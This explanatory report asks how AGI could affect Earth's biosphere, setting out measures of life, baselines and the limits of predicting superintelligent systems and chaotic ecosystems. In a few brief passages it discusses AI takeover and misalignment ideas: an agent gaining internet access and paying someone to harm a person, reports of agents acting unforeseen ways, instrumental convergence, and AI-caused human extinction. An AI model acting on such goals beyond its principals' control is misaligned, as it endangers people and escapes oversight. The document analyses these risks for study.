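# Assessing how artificial general intelligence would affect life on Earth

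## What is being asked, and how to measure the answer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most or all intellectual work. Definitions vary, and researchers disagree about whether any such system exists or is near. Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than the best humans in virtually every field. Most writing on either subject concerns the effects on people. This report also considers the effects on the rest of the biosphere, which is all living things on Earth together with the air, water and soil they live in. Almost no matter enters or leaves the biosphere, but energy passes through it, arriving as sunlight and leaving as heat. Plants and microbes capture a small part of the sunlight.

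Some people expect AGI to wreck the biosphere, others expect it to repair the damage humans have done, and many say nobody can know.

### Two claims that travel together

When people say "nobody can know" what a future with AGI would be like, they usually mean both that its details are unpredictable (which machines AGI would build, where, in what order and for what purpose) and that nothing useful can be said about it at all. They often argue for the first claim and then assume the second, which does not follow from it. A water company can't predict which taps its customers will open tomorrow morning, but it knows roughly how much water the town will use and the most that the mains can carry.

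The analogy is limited because in some systems a small unknown detail does decide the total. Whether a biosphere shared with AGI is such a system needs a separate argument. But the second claim is so sweeping that one well-founded bound on one quantity is enough to refute it, provided the bound is narrow enough to be useful. A statement about the future counts as useful here if it rules out an outcome that someone would otherwise have to plan for, or if it shifts the odds enough to change a decision. Anyone who holds the second claim also has no grounds for saying that wildlife would be fine.

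Part of the confusion comes from mixing up four kinds of statement. A forecast gives the probability that something will happen by a given date, such as a 70% chance of rain in Lyon tomorrow. A projection describes what would follow if stated assumptions held, but doesn't imply that they will. For example, a bank's savings calculator shows what a deposit would become after twenty years at 3% interest. A scenario is a consistent account of one possible future, used to explore consequences. A family might work out how it would pay the rent if one parent lost a job, even if nobody thinks that likely. A physical limit is a value that no technology can exceed because of conservation laws or thermodynamics. Heating a litre of water from 20 °C to boiling point takes about 335 kilojoules, so a kettle that puts 2 kilowatts of heat into the water needs nearly three minutes, whatever its design.

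Forecasts, projections and scenarios can go wrong in different ways. Events that a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. A projection can be calculated correctly and still describe a future that doesn't happen. A scenario is neither true nor false, but it can be incoherent or useless. Much of the alarm about AGI's effects on the planet, and some of the reassurance, comes from mistaking projections or scenarios for forecasts.

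### Where AI stands in late 2026

In September 2026 ARC Prize, the testing organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, published its results for OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra. The puzzles are small games without instructions, all of which humans can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. The games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of the world. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and declined to call Astra AGI. OpenAI had drawn a bolder conclusion, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, but ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop said the evidence was lacking.

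Whether a system counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores models on ten mental abilities worth 10% each. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this kind of test requires parity across all the abilities, so a system that excels in some but is very weak in one fails it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human standard altogether, arguing that human cognition is not general either. It also objects that definitions based on "cognitive tasks" leave out physical ones such as moving about.

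That last complaint matters here because software affects the biosphere through mines, farms, power stations and buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. A system could score 100% in a laboratory without affecting any ecosystem, while millions of copies of a system that falls short of AGI could have a large effect. Assessments are therefore better off tracking physical quantities than waiting for agreement on what counts as AGI.

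### Ways to measure an effect on life

The most literal measure is how much life there is. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) combines hundreds of studies to estimate the mass of carbon in the living bodies of every kingdom of life. Carbon is used because organisms contain very different amounts of water. One gigatonne of carbon (Gt C) is a billion tonnes.

| Group | Mass (Gt C) | Uncertainty |
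|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | 1.2-fold |
| Bacteria | 70 | 10-fold |
| Fungi | 12 | 3-fold |
| Archaea (single-celled, distinct from bacteria) | 7 | 13-fold |
| Protists (amoebae, many algae and others) | 4 | 4-fold |
| Animals | 2 | 5-fold |
| – fish | 0.7 | |
| – livestock | 0.1 | |
| – humans | 0.06 | |
| – wild mammals | 0.007 | |
| Viruses | 0.2 | 20-fold |
| All life | 550 | 1.7-fold |

A tenfold uncertainty means that the true figure for bacteria could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 700. Researchers count cells in scattered samples, multiply by the volume of water or rock, and multiply again by the carbon in a typical cell, so the errors compound. The estimate for plants is more certain because forest surveys and satellites provide independent checks.

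Animals, the creatures most people have in mind when they worry about life on Earth, make up only about 0.4% of total biomass, far less than the error in the total. Wild mammals make up roughly one part in 80,000. About 15% of all living carbon is in the deep subsurface, under the sea floor or more than eight metres below the land, in microbes that take months to thousands of years to replace themselves. Destroying life on Earth in the literal sense would mean killing these microbes too, which hardly anyone who uses the phrase has in mind.

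Biomass is also a poor measure of biological activity. About 70% of plant mass is stems and trunks, which are mostly wood. Life on land contains about 470 Gt C and life in the ocean about 6 Gt C, but they produce roughly equal amounts of new growth each year.

Extinction rate is the measure conservationists know best. It is expressed in extinctions per million species-years, so at a rate of 1, a world with a million species loses one a year. *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* gives 0.1 to 1 as the background rate and 150 to 260 for the past 500 years. The rate depends a good deal on which species are counted. The same article gives 243 for mammals since 1900 and 18 to 26 for plants. Stolte (2025), in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, describes an analysis by the biologists Kristen Saban and John Wiens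 that found 912 recorded extinctions over 500 years, in data covering almost two million species. That works out to about 0.9, which is within the background range. This figure is a minimum, because biologists closely monitor only a small fraction of those species (the analysis had threat assessments for 163,000), and small invertebrates in particular can disappear unnoticed.

A less familiar measure captures competition between people and everything else. Net primary production is the new biomass that plants and other photosynthesisers make in a year. Roux, Kaufmann and colleagues (2023), in *Product level dataset on embodied human appropriation of net primary production*, compare what natural vegetation would produce on a piece of land with what remains in the ecosystem after harvest under present use:

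human appropriation = growth of the natural vegetation − growth left after harvest

Suppose a hectare of natural forest would grow 10 tonnes a year. A farmer clears it and plants a crop that grows 7 tonnes, of which 5 go to market and 2 remain for insects, birds and soil life. People have then appropriated 8 tonnes, or 80%, made up of the 5 tonnes harvested and the 3 tonnes of growth lost by clearing the forest. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* states that other organisms cannot use what people take, and cites regional figures of 60 to 100%. The measure cannot exceed 100%, which makes it useful for thinking about a very large economy.

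Land conversion is the easiest measure to see from the air, but definitions differ. *Nature's Dangerous Decline 'Unprecedented'; Species Extinction Rates 'Accelerating'*, a 2019 release from IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, reports that human actions have significantly altered three-quarters of the land environment and about 66% of the marine environment. Crops and livestock take up much less, a little over a third of the land surface, according to the United Nations' *Current global response insufficient* (2019). The last measure, surface temperature, is a condition for life rather than an amount of it. It belongs on the list because everything that lives at the surface is exposed to it, and because physicists can calculate it from an energy budget without knowing what anyone intends.

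### The measures disagree

A count of extinct species can suggest a mild loss even when the total mass of animals has collapsed. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850*, a 2025 study, estimates that wild marine mammals, such as whales and seals, have lost about 70% of their mass since the 1850s, while only about 2% of their species are recorded as extinct.

The same study estimates that total mammal mass has nearly tripled since the 1850s, even though wild mammal mass has more than halved. In the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and their domestic animals together. People and domestic animals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Nautilus puts the wild share in 2020 at roughly 5%. Over a longer span, Bar-On and colleagues find that total mammal mass rose fourfold while wild mammal mass fell sixfold. However, *Underrated past herbivore densities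 could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that the figure for the time before the great extinctions rests on one uncertain estimate from 2008, which the press has mostly repeated without the caveat.

An AGI could raise the total amount of life on Earth and still be a catastrophe for wildlife. If bacteria doubled while every wild mammal died, total biomass would rise by about 70 Gt C. The measures also differ in whether losses can be reversed, since a forest can regain its carbon within centuries but a lost species does not return.

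Human extinction would not count as a disaster on any of the measures above, which is a reason to ask about it separately. It would remove 0.06 Gt C of biomass and one species, and human appropriation of plant growth would drop to zero.

### The baseline

The biosphere is changing fast without AGI, so a comparison with today's world would credit or blame AGI for things that were going to happen anyway. The baseline is what would happen to the biosphere without AGI, and the effect of AGI is the gap between two futures at the same date:

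effect at time *t* = measure at *t* with AGI − measure at *t* without AGI

Suppose, using invented numbers, that forest cover would fall from 59% of its original extent to 55% by 2060 without AGI, and to 53% with it. The effect of AGI would be a loss of two percentage points, not the full six-point decline. If cover with AGI were 57% instead, the effect would be a gain of two points, even though forests would still have shrunk.

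There are decent figures for the starting point. PBScience's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025) tracks nine processes that keep the Earth system stable, each with a "boundary" that the scientists judge to be the limit of safety. It reports that seven have been breached. Globaia's *A Living Field Guide* (2026), the companion site to the next edition, still lists seven. For land, *Breaching planetary boundaries* (Stenzel, Ben Uri and colleagues, 2025) uses a vegetation model to map where human use has pushed ecosystems past a local limit.

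| Measure | Latest figure | Boundary | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinctions per million species-years | 100–1,000 | 10 | PBScience |
| Plant growth taken by people | 30% | 10% | PBScience |
| Forest, as share of original cover | 59% | 75% | PBScience |
| Carbon dioxide in the air | 423 parts per million | 350 | PBScience |
| Extra heating from human activity | 2.97 watts per square metre | 1 | PBScience |
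| Land past its local limit | 60%, with 38% at high risk | – | Stenzel and colleagues |
| Freshwater devoted to crops and livestock | nearly 75% (2019) | – | United Nations |

The year 2024 was the first with global temperatures more than 1.5 °C above the pre-industrial level. The Natural History Museum's *One million animals and plants face extinction* reports an IPBES estimate that around one million animal and plant species face extinction.

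Projecting these trends is harder, and specialists disagree even about their recent direction. PBScience reports no sign of improvement in extinctions. Saban and Wiens find that the rate for plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago and has since fallen, partly because of conservation. In a companion paper, *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, Wiens and Saban (2025) count 102 genera lost in 500 years, most of them mammals and birds, and dispute the claim of an accelerating mass extinction. *Circling the drain* is much more pessimistic, but it relies on different evidence: land vegetation has about half the mass it had before farming, and wildlife makes up about 1% of vertebrate mass by the paper's count. Much of this disagreement again comes from using different measures. Saban and Wiens also note that past extinctions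 mostly struck island species after people brought in rats, pigs and goats, whereas today's threatened species mostly live on continents and are losing their habitat. A baseline that extends past losses in a straight line would therefore be based on the wrong cause.

The future without AGI is therefore itself a projection, and it depends on farming, energy and conservation policy. Climate and biodiversity bodies handle this by using several scenarios. A future without AGI would still include AI, since data centres already use power and water, and today's systems would keep spreading even if progress stopped short of AGI. Assessors have to say whether they are comparing AGI with ordinary AI or with no AI. The effect of AGI could be beneficial or harmful. IPBES lists technological innovation among the forces behind the decline of nature, and says that it has reduced the damage in some cases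 and increased it in others.

### Four test questions

The claim "AGI will destroy life on Earth" is too vague for any evidence to settle. It has no date or condition, "life" could mean wood, microbes, whales or people, and "destroy" could mean anything from a bad century to sterilisation. Four narrower questions cover most of what people seem to mean.

- (a) How much electricity, water and land will the world's data centres use in 2030? The measures are terawatt-hours, cubic metres and square kilometres. The condition is that construction goes on roughly as companies now plan, with or without AGI.
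- (b) How much waste heat would the economy release some decades after AGI arrives, if its energy use grew at a stated yearly rate? Waste heat is the heat released when energy is used, whatever its source and however clean. The measure is watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, and the degrees of warming that follow.
- (c) Would an economy run by AGI leave room for wild ecosystems in 2100? The measures are the share of land and the share of plant growth that remain outside the economy's use. The condition is that AGI systems, and not people, decide how land and energy get used.
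- (d) How likely is AI to cause human extinction by 2100, and what would that mean for other species? The measure for the first half is a probability. For the second half it is the change in biomass, extinction rate and land use against the baseline.

Anyone can check an answer to (a) in a few years. An answer to (b) is a projection that depends on a growth rate someone has to choose and defend. The date in (c) is a convention, taken from (d) so that the two can be compared. The condition in (c) may never be met.

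The probability in (d) has no such condition, which confuses people. Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, and a 10% chance of killing everyone by then if it does arrive, should answer 5% (leaving aside any danger from lesser AI). Someone else who answers 10% may hold the same views but be giving only the second number.

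## Why the actions of a more intelligent system cannot be predicted in detail

The argument that nobody can predict the details of a world with AGI began with a problem in writing fiction. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, recalls in his story collection *True Names and Other Dangers* that he never wrote the story he thought important, about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. He once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell rejected it: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can say that a character has a perfect memory, but can't write out the character's brilliant plan without being clever enough to think of it.

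Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, applied the problem to history as well as fiction. He expected people to create superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and progress to become much faster once they did. He called this event the Singularity, a point at which "our old models must be discarded". Science-fiction writers were the first to notice the difficulty, which he described as "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their most extravagant inventions millions of years ahead, but now found that even careful extrapolation soon led to a future they could not know. Other writers call the wall a prediction horizon. The event horizon thesis, named after the boundary that hides the inside of a black hole, holds that the results of superintelligence would be unpredictable in a way that the results of earlier inventions were not.

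Vinge's essay supports this with comparisons rather than a proof. He writes that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. That comparison is about control, since a rabbit might learn exactly when the farmer comes round and still have no say in what he does. His comparison of speeds bears more directly on prediction. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can run "what if" experiments in their heads, and he expected machines to outpace people by just as much. He also thought speed was the lesser difference, because a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never produce a human insight.

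Vinge thought some features of superhuman minds could still be guessed. In the same essay, he guesses that they would exchange information far faster than speech allows and could copy and merge parts of themselves.

### The chess argument

Chess allows a more exact version. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI theory, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The argument has four steps:

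1. Suppose you could predict every move that Deep Blue would make.
2. You could then play as well as Deep Blue, by always making the move you predicted for it.
3. You cannot play as well as Deep Blue.
4. So you cannot predict every move that it would make.

The logic is sound, but the conclusion is weaker than it looks, because someone who can't predict every move may still predict most of them. A club player can see that Deep Blue will recapture a queen, and might even guess thirty-nine of its forty moves but lose because of the one they missed.

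A reader of the entry objected that you could do all of Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper, and so find its exact moves. That works for any program whose code you have, as long as it uses no randomness, but it takes far too long. If a machine examines 100 million positions a second, someone who needs a second for each position would take just over three years to reproduce one second of its play. The argument therefore applies to what people can predict in their own heads in the time available, not to what they can predict with another computer that plays equally well. People might also use one AI system to predict another, but they would then have to trust the first.

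In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Yampolskiy generalises the argument. He claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

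The weak point is the claim that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as intelligent as the system. This holds if you predict by working out the best decision yourself, but people often predict in other ways. A hospital receptionist who knows nothing about surgery may know that a brilliant surgeon never operates on Fridays. The proof only rules out accurately predicting all of a superintelligence's decisions, including the hardest. Yampolskiy accepts that people could still do better than random guessing, and says they can usually predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps, just as they can predict the outcome of common physical processes without following each atom.

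### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar conclusion about human history in the 1950s. He was arguing against the belief, which he found in Marxism and elsewhere, that scientific laws fix the course of history. As McDonough (2021) explains in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, Popper reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that no scientific method can predict the growth of scientific knowledge, because predicting a discovery in full would mean having already made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who forecast mass starvation because he expected population to outgrow the food supply. Malthus could not have known what later generations would learn about producing food.

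Unlike Vinge, who compares two kinds of mind, Popper compares one society at two dates, so his argument applies to any society that is still learning, with or without AGI. If AGI sped up discovery, forecasts based on today's farming or energy technology would go out of date sooner.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the argument is close to circular. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then nobody has it now by definition, but that doesn't prove that any important discoveries lie ahead. The article still treats such discoveries as likely, based on past experience rather than logic. Two of its other points matter more for assessing AGI. People will probably keep most of what they know now, including the laws of mathematics and science. And a rough idea of an invention can come well before a working design. In the early twentieth century, for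 example, some people foresaw television but didn't know how to build a set.

Popper said that his argument "does not refute the possibility of every kind of social prediction". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he distinguished conditional predictions ("if X takes place, then Y will take place") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will take place"). Most predictions in natural science are conditional. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, but human society is neither isolated nor repetitive. Popper also warned against treating a trend as a law, since a trend can reverse when the conditions behind it change. His argument still allows conditional predictions, which are close to projections.

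### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

People who can't predict the moves in a game may still be able to predict the result. Deep Blue's programmers did not know where it would move next, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to expect that it usually would. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue.

Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you write down a probability for every legal move. Another player, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random using your probabilities. If you gave a bishop move 60%, a pawn move 30% and a queen sacrifice 10%, RandomBlue would sacrifice its queen in that position one time in ten. In any given position, you assign the same probabilities to both players' moves, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

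Suppose, for illustration, that on every turn you assign a total probability of 10% to moves that look like blunders, and that your probabilities are well calibrated, so Deep Blue makes such a move on a tenth of its turns. In a game of forty moves, each player will make about four of them. RandomBlue's four are mostly real blunders, because they were picked at random, and it has only about a 1.5% chance of getting through the game without one. Deep Blue's four are mostly moves that you misjudged, because it compared each with the alternatives and rated it best. A move that looks terrible should therefore make you worry about your own position if Deep Blue plays it, but not if RandomBlue does.

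Your forecast of the result therefore relies on knowing that Deep Blue chooses its moves to win, which your list of probabilities leaves out. With unlimited computing power, you could follow every line of play to the end, and your list would no longer lack this information.

Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for cases where we cannot predict a more capable agent's actions but can be fairly sure of their result. As a chess program gets stronger, for example, we become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win.

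You can confidently predict that Deep Blue will win, without predicting its moves, only if you know its goal and it is able to reach that goal. If IBM had secretly rebuilt Deep Blue to lose as fast as possible, it would have searched just as skilfully, and your prediction would have been wrong. Deep Blue also could not win with only its king left, and if two equally strong programs played each other, you would have no reason to favour either. People would dispute both an AGI's goal and its ability to reach it, whereas in chess the programmers chose the goal themselves and anyone could look up the past results.

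Even when both conditions hold, you can be confident only about outcomes that the goal covers. You may be sure that Deep Blue will win and have no idea how many pawns will be left on the board, because its goal doesn't depend on that number. Similarly, many goals that an AGI might have don't depend on what happens to wild animals, so their fate would depend on how the AGI reached its goal, which nobody can predict. Some theorists reply that very different goals would create the same demand for energy and materials, a claim known as instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares count some of the consequences among their "easy calls".

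### Where the argument breaks down

The chess argument only works for games too complicated for people to play perfectly. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) as the opposite case. Anyone who knows the basic strategy can play it perfectly, so even a superintelligence could only draw against them. But that holds only if the machine can do nothing except make moves in the game. A machine that gained internet access could pay a bystander to punch the human player, and the real world is much harder to analyse than a grid of nine squares. In 2026 AI developers reported that some of their agents had acted in ways the developers had not foreseen.

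A surprising action doesn't prove superior intelligence. A program less capable than a person overall can still surprise people by searching among options they find hard to handle. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about surprising algorithms can be seen this way.

Some actions are physically impossible, however intelligent the agent is. Yampolskiy quotes the example of turning lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Chemical reactions rearrange atoms without changing their nuclei, and lead can become gold only if its nuclei change.

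People in the past also misjudged what was possible. Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house might have understood the idea of running river water over its surfaces. But Yudkowsky argues that they would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they lacked the facts that explain why it works. An AGI's designs might look just as meaningless to people today. However, a physicist who had never seen an air conditioner could work out that any machine that pumps heat from a cool room into hotter air has to use energy and release more heat outdoors than it takes from the room. Known physical laws can turn out to be wrong, but their replacements have usually agreed with them closely under familiar conditions.

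Vingean uncertainty stops being a useful concept when a system has no stable or known goal. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) points out that the outputs of AI systems are partly random, and that a system may form goals only very indirectly related to the objective of its training. Yampolskiy adds that people may know a goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better". People then can't use the system's intelligence to predict either its actions or their result, and have to rely on its past behaviour and on physical limits. The same problem arises if there are many AGI systems with conflicting goals, because each may be very good at achieving its goals and people still couldn't predict which will succeed.

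### What undecidability proves

Some writers support the case for unpredictability with Rice's theorem, a mathematical result published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what programs compute, such as whether a program ever gives a particular answer. It states that no method can decide for every possible program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which relies on Alan Turing's 1936 discovery that no method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish running. For example, the property might be that a program answers "stop" when it receives the word "flood". For any program and input, one can write a new program that first runs the old one on that input and, if the old one finishes, answers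 "stop" to whatever it receives. The new program has the property exactly when the old one finishes. A perfect test for the property would therefore reveal which programs finish, contradicting Turing's result.

The theorem is about methods that work for every program. No method can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution, but *x* + 2 = 5 clearly has one. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) call an AI system aligned if its outputs always meet a stated requirement. They accept that no method can check every AI system for alignment, but show that engineers could build an unlimited number of aligned systems by starting with components proved to be safe and combining them only in ways that keep the proof valid.

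An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops, so in principle someone could check that it meets a requirement by testing it on every input. This is impractical because, if each input is 1,000 bits long, the number of possible inputs has 302 digits. Melo and colleagues also describe a method that takes less computation, a filter that replaces any output that fails the requirement with a harmless standard one. These guarantees can fail when developers run a network in a loop, as they do to make an agent, because the loop might never end. Limiting the number of steps solves that problem.

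AGI would still be hard to check. Developers do not assemble today's leading systems from proven components, and Melo and colleagues concede that the main difficulty with their filter would be writing down the requirement. A proof about a program's outputs also wouldn't show how those outputs affect a river. But Rice's theorem applies to the kind of software found in washing machines as much as to AGI, and people predict what washing machines will do without much trouble. So showing that a particular system is unpredictable requires evidence about that system.

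The broad pattern of a system's behaviour can be predictable even when the detail is not. Stephen Wolfram holds that nobody can predict the complex behaviour of some programs without running them, a property he calls computational irreducibility. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change state according to simple rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that they could predict the large-scale behaviour of some irreducible processes if they ignored the small-scale details.

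### Replies to Vinge

Several writers thought that Vinge had overstated his case, and in 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected their comments and added his own. Hanson agreed that new kinds of mind might make the future harder to predict, but he didn't think they would make it impossible. He rejected the comparison between people trying to understand such minds and goldfish trying to understand people. Goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought, he argued, but people can think abstractly and already have general theories of language, logic and computation that apply to minds unlike their own. He also doubted that Vinge believed the future was unknowable, since Vinge admitted that he liked to think about what would happen after such minds appeared.

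Hanson is more convincing about understanding than about prediction, because someone can fully understand how chess programs work and still be unable to predict a program's next move.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the claim of unpredictability is a strong one, since it means that people know little about a world with superintelligence and can't find out more. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make things go well, because they could not foresee the results of their efforts. Bostrom also made some predictions, which Yampolskiy quotes. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing agents, people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. He also thought the world would probably settle into whatever state best served the values of the superintelligence's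 creators.

That last prediction depends on the assumption that the creators manage to give the system their own values. Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake could prevent this. He also thought that someone who knew the system's values might still be unable to work out which physical arrangement of the world would best serve those values.

Michael Nielsen, another contributor, set a lower standard, by which a future is predictable to some extent if there is reason to think some possibilities are more likely than others. Before the 1996 US presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence strongly favoured him. Nielsen proposed starting with the possibilities that physics excludes. In 1982 researchers used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. That limit applies to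 every future machine, and the researchers could find it without knowing what those machines would be like. Nielsen was much less confident about predicting social, political and economic institutions.

Another writer in the collection expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". The writer argued that even a superintelligence would have to wait for the results of experiments, raise money and work with slower people and organisations, so the physical world would change more slowly than the thinking behind it. If that is right, trends in mining or construction could remain informative for a while after AGI arrived. The writer made an exception for a world where full-blown nanotechnology and robotics came first.

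Yudkowsky took the opposite side in 1998 and went further than Vinge. He claimed that evolution, the familiar large-scale laws of physics and game theory would all stop being reliable guides, and he dismissed the question of what life would be like afterwards. In his later account of Vingean uncertainty, he explicitly rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

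### Which statements survive

One way to test a statement about AGI and the biosphere is to ask whether it would still hold if the system found a method that nobody has thought of. The chess argument undermines statements that fail this test, but it does not show whether the others are true. The examples in the table are invented.

| Statement | Still holds with an unforeseen method? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
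| AGI will cover the Sahara with solar panels by 2070 | No | It names a particular method and place |
| AGI could not harm deep-sea fish, because nobody can think of a way | No | It relies on people having thought of every method |
| If an economy uses ten times as much energy on Earth, it will release about ten times as much heat | Yes | It follows from the conservation of energy |
| If AGI systems aim to preserve wild forests and are able to, wild forests will survive | Yes | It depends on the goal and the ability to reach it, not the method |
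| There is a 20% chance that wild land will halve by 2100 | Possibly | The 20% has to allow for methods that nobody has thought of |

The second row applies to alarming statements as well as reassuring ones. "AGI would have to clear the rainforests, because there is no other way to get the land" fails for the same reason. The fourth row passes easily because its two conditions greatly narrow the claim. Without them, the claim is much bolder, and the argument does not support it.

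The test matters only when the system is better than people at whatever the statement is about. The chess argument hardly applies to how much electricity data centres will use in 2030, because that depends largely on what human managers build and what human officials permit. A statement can also pass the test and be false. A forecast about a forest can go wrong even if no intelligent agent is involved, because small differences grow into large ones in a chaotic system.

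## Why ecosystems and societies are hard to predict

Even if an AGI published its plans in full, nobody could work out all their effects on living things. Publishing them would remove the Vingean uncertainty about the AGI's choices, but the plans would still act on rivers, forests and markets that people can't predict in detail, partly because information is missing and partly because of chaos, in which small differences grow into large ones.

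### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) uses a simplified pinball table to show that chaos limits the predictions of any intelligence. The ball rolls without friction among three disks arranged in a triangle, and changes direction only when it hits one. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between disks is 5 cm. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

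Imagine two launches at the same speed, along parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart. The balls hit the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, where the surface faces in slightly different directions. The difference in direction is at least *d*/*R* (in radians), and reflection doubles it. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, their paths have spread apart:

separation after one bounce ≥ (2*L*/*R*) × *d* = 5*d*

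Each further bounce multiplies the separation by at least five. If the balls start a ten-billionth of a metre apart, about the width of an atom, they are at least 2.4 cm apart after 12 bounces, because 5¹² is about 244 million. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it.

Launching the ball more precisely does little to extend the prediction. Someone who can place the ball to within a hundredth of a millimetre can predict fewer than five bounces, and making the launch 100,000 times more precise adds only about seven more. Placing the ball more precisely than an atom's width wouldn't help, because quantum mechanics makes its velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain. The prediction would still fail after a similar number of bounces.

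An AGI would face the same limit on prediction, so it might try to protect a species and wipe it out by mistake. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's calculation, makes the general point in the title of a related post, *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*.

Heninger admits that some people are very good at pinball. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp, which keeps it away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that the figure of 12 bounces therefore doesn't show a limit on how well someone can play. Another reader objected that controlling a system is a different problem from predicting it.

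An AGI might be able to hold a lake's algae near a chosen level even if it couldn't forecast them for next year. It could measure the lake every day and correct any change, much as a cyclist stays upright by correcting each wobble without being able to predict how the bicycle will wobble a minute later. But this only works for things the AGI monitors and can adjust, and it might ignore most wild species.

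### How far ahead ecologists can see

Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015), in *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, propose a standard way to measure how long a forecast stays useful. A researcher first chooses a score for how well forecasts match events, such as the correlation between predicted and actual numbers, and then sets the lowest score that the forecast's users would accept. The forecast horizon is the time at which the average score drops below that threshold.

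For a chaotic system, there is a rough formula:

*T* ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Here *T* is the horizon, δ is the initial error, Δ is the largest error the user can accept, and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. On the pinball table, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. If δ is an atom's width and Δ is 2 cm, the horizon is 12 bounces. Because the formula uses a logarithm, better data adds time to the horizon instead of multiplying it. If errors in a population forecast double every month, a count that is ten times as accurate adds about 3.3 months, whether the original horizon was three months or thirty.

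Petchey and colleagues tried the method on the Ricker model, a simple equation for a population that breeds once per generation:

next generation = *N* × e^(*r*(1 − *N*/*K*))

*N* is the present number of animals, *K* is the number the habitat can support and *r* is the growth rate. When *r* is high enough, crowding causes a crash, the population booms again, and it never settles down. Researchers ran the model once and treated the result as the true population, then ran it again with slightly wrong values to produce a forecast. The correlation between the two started close to 1 and fell to nearly zero within 30 generations. When they added random variation in individual births and deaths to the true population, the forecasts failed much sooner, however accurate the other values were.

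Real populations can be just as hard to predict. Researchers kept plankton from the Baltic Sea in a laboratory tank for about eight years and sampled it 690 times, but they could predict its numbers only 15 to 30 days ahead. The spread of influenza is also chaotic, but forecasters have predicted the peak of an outbreak up to seven weeks ahead.

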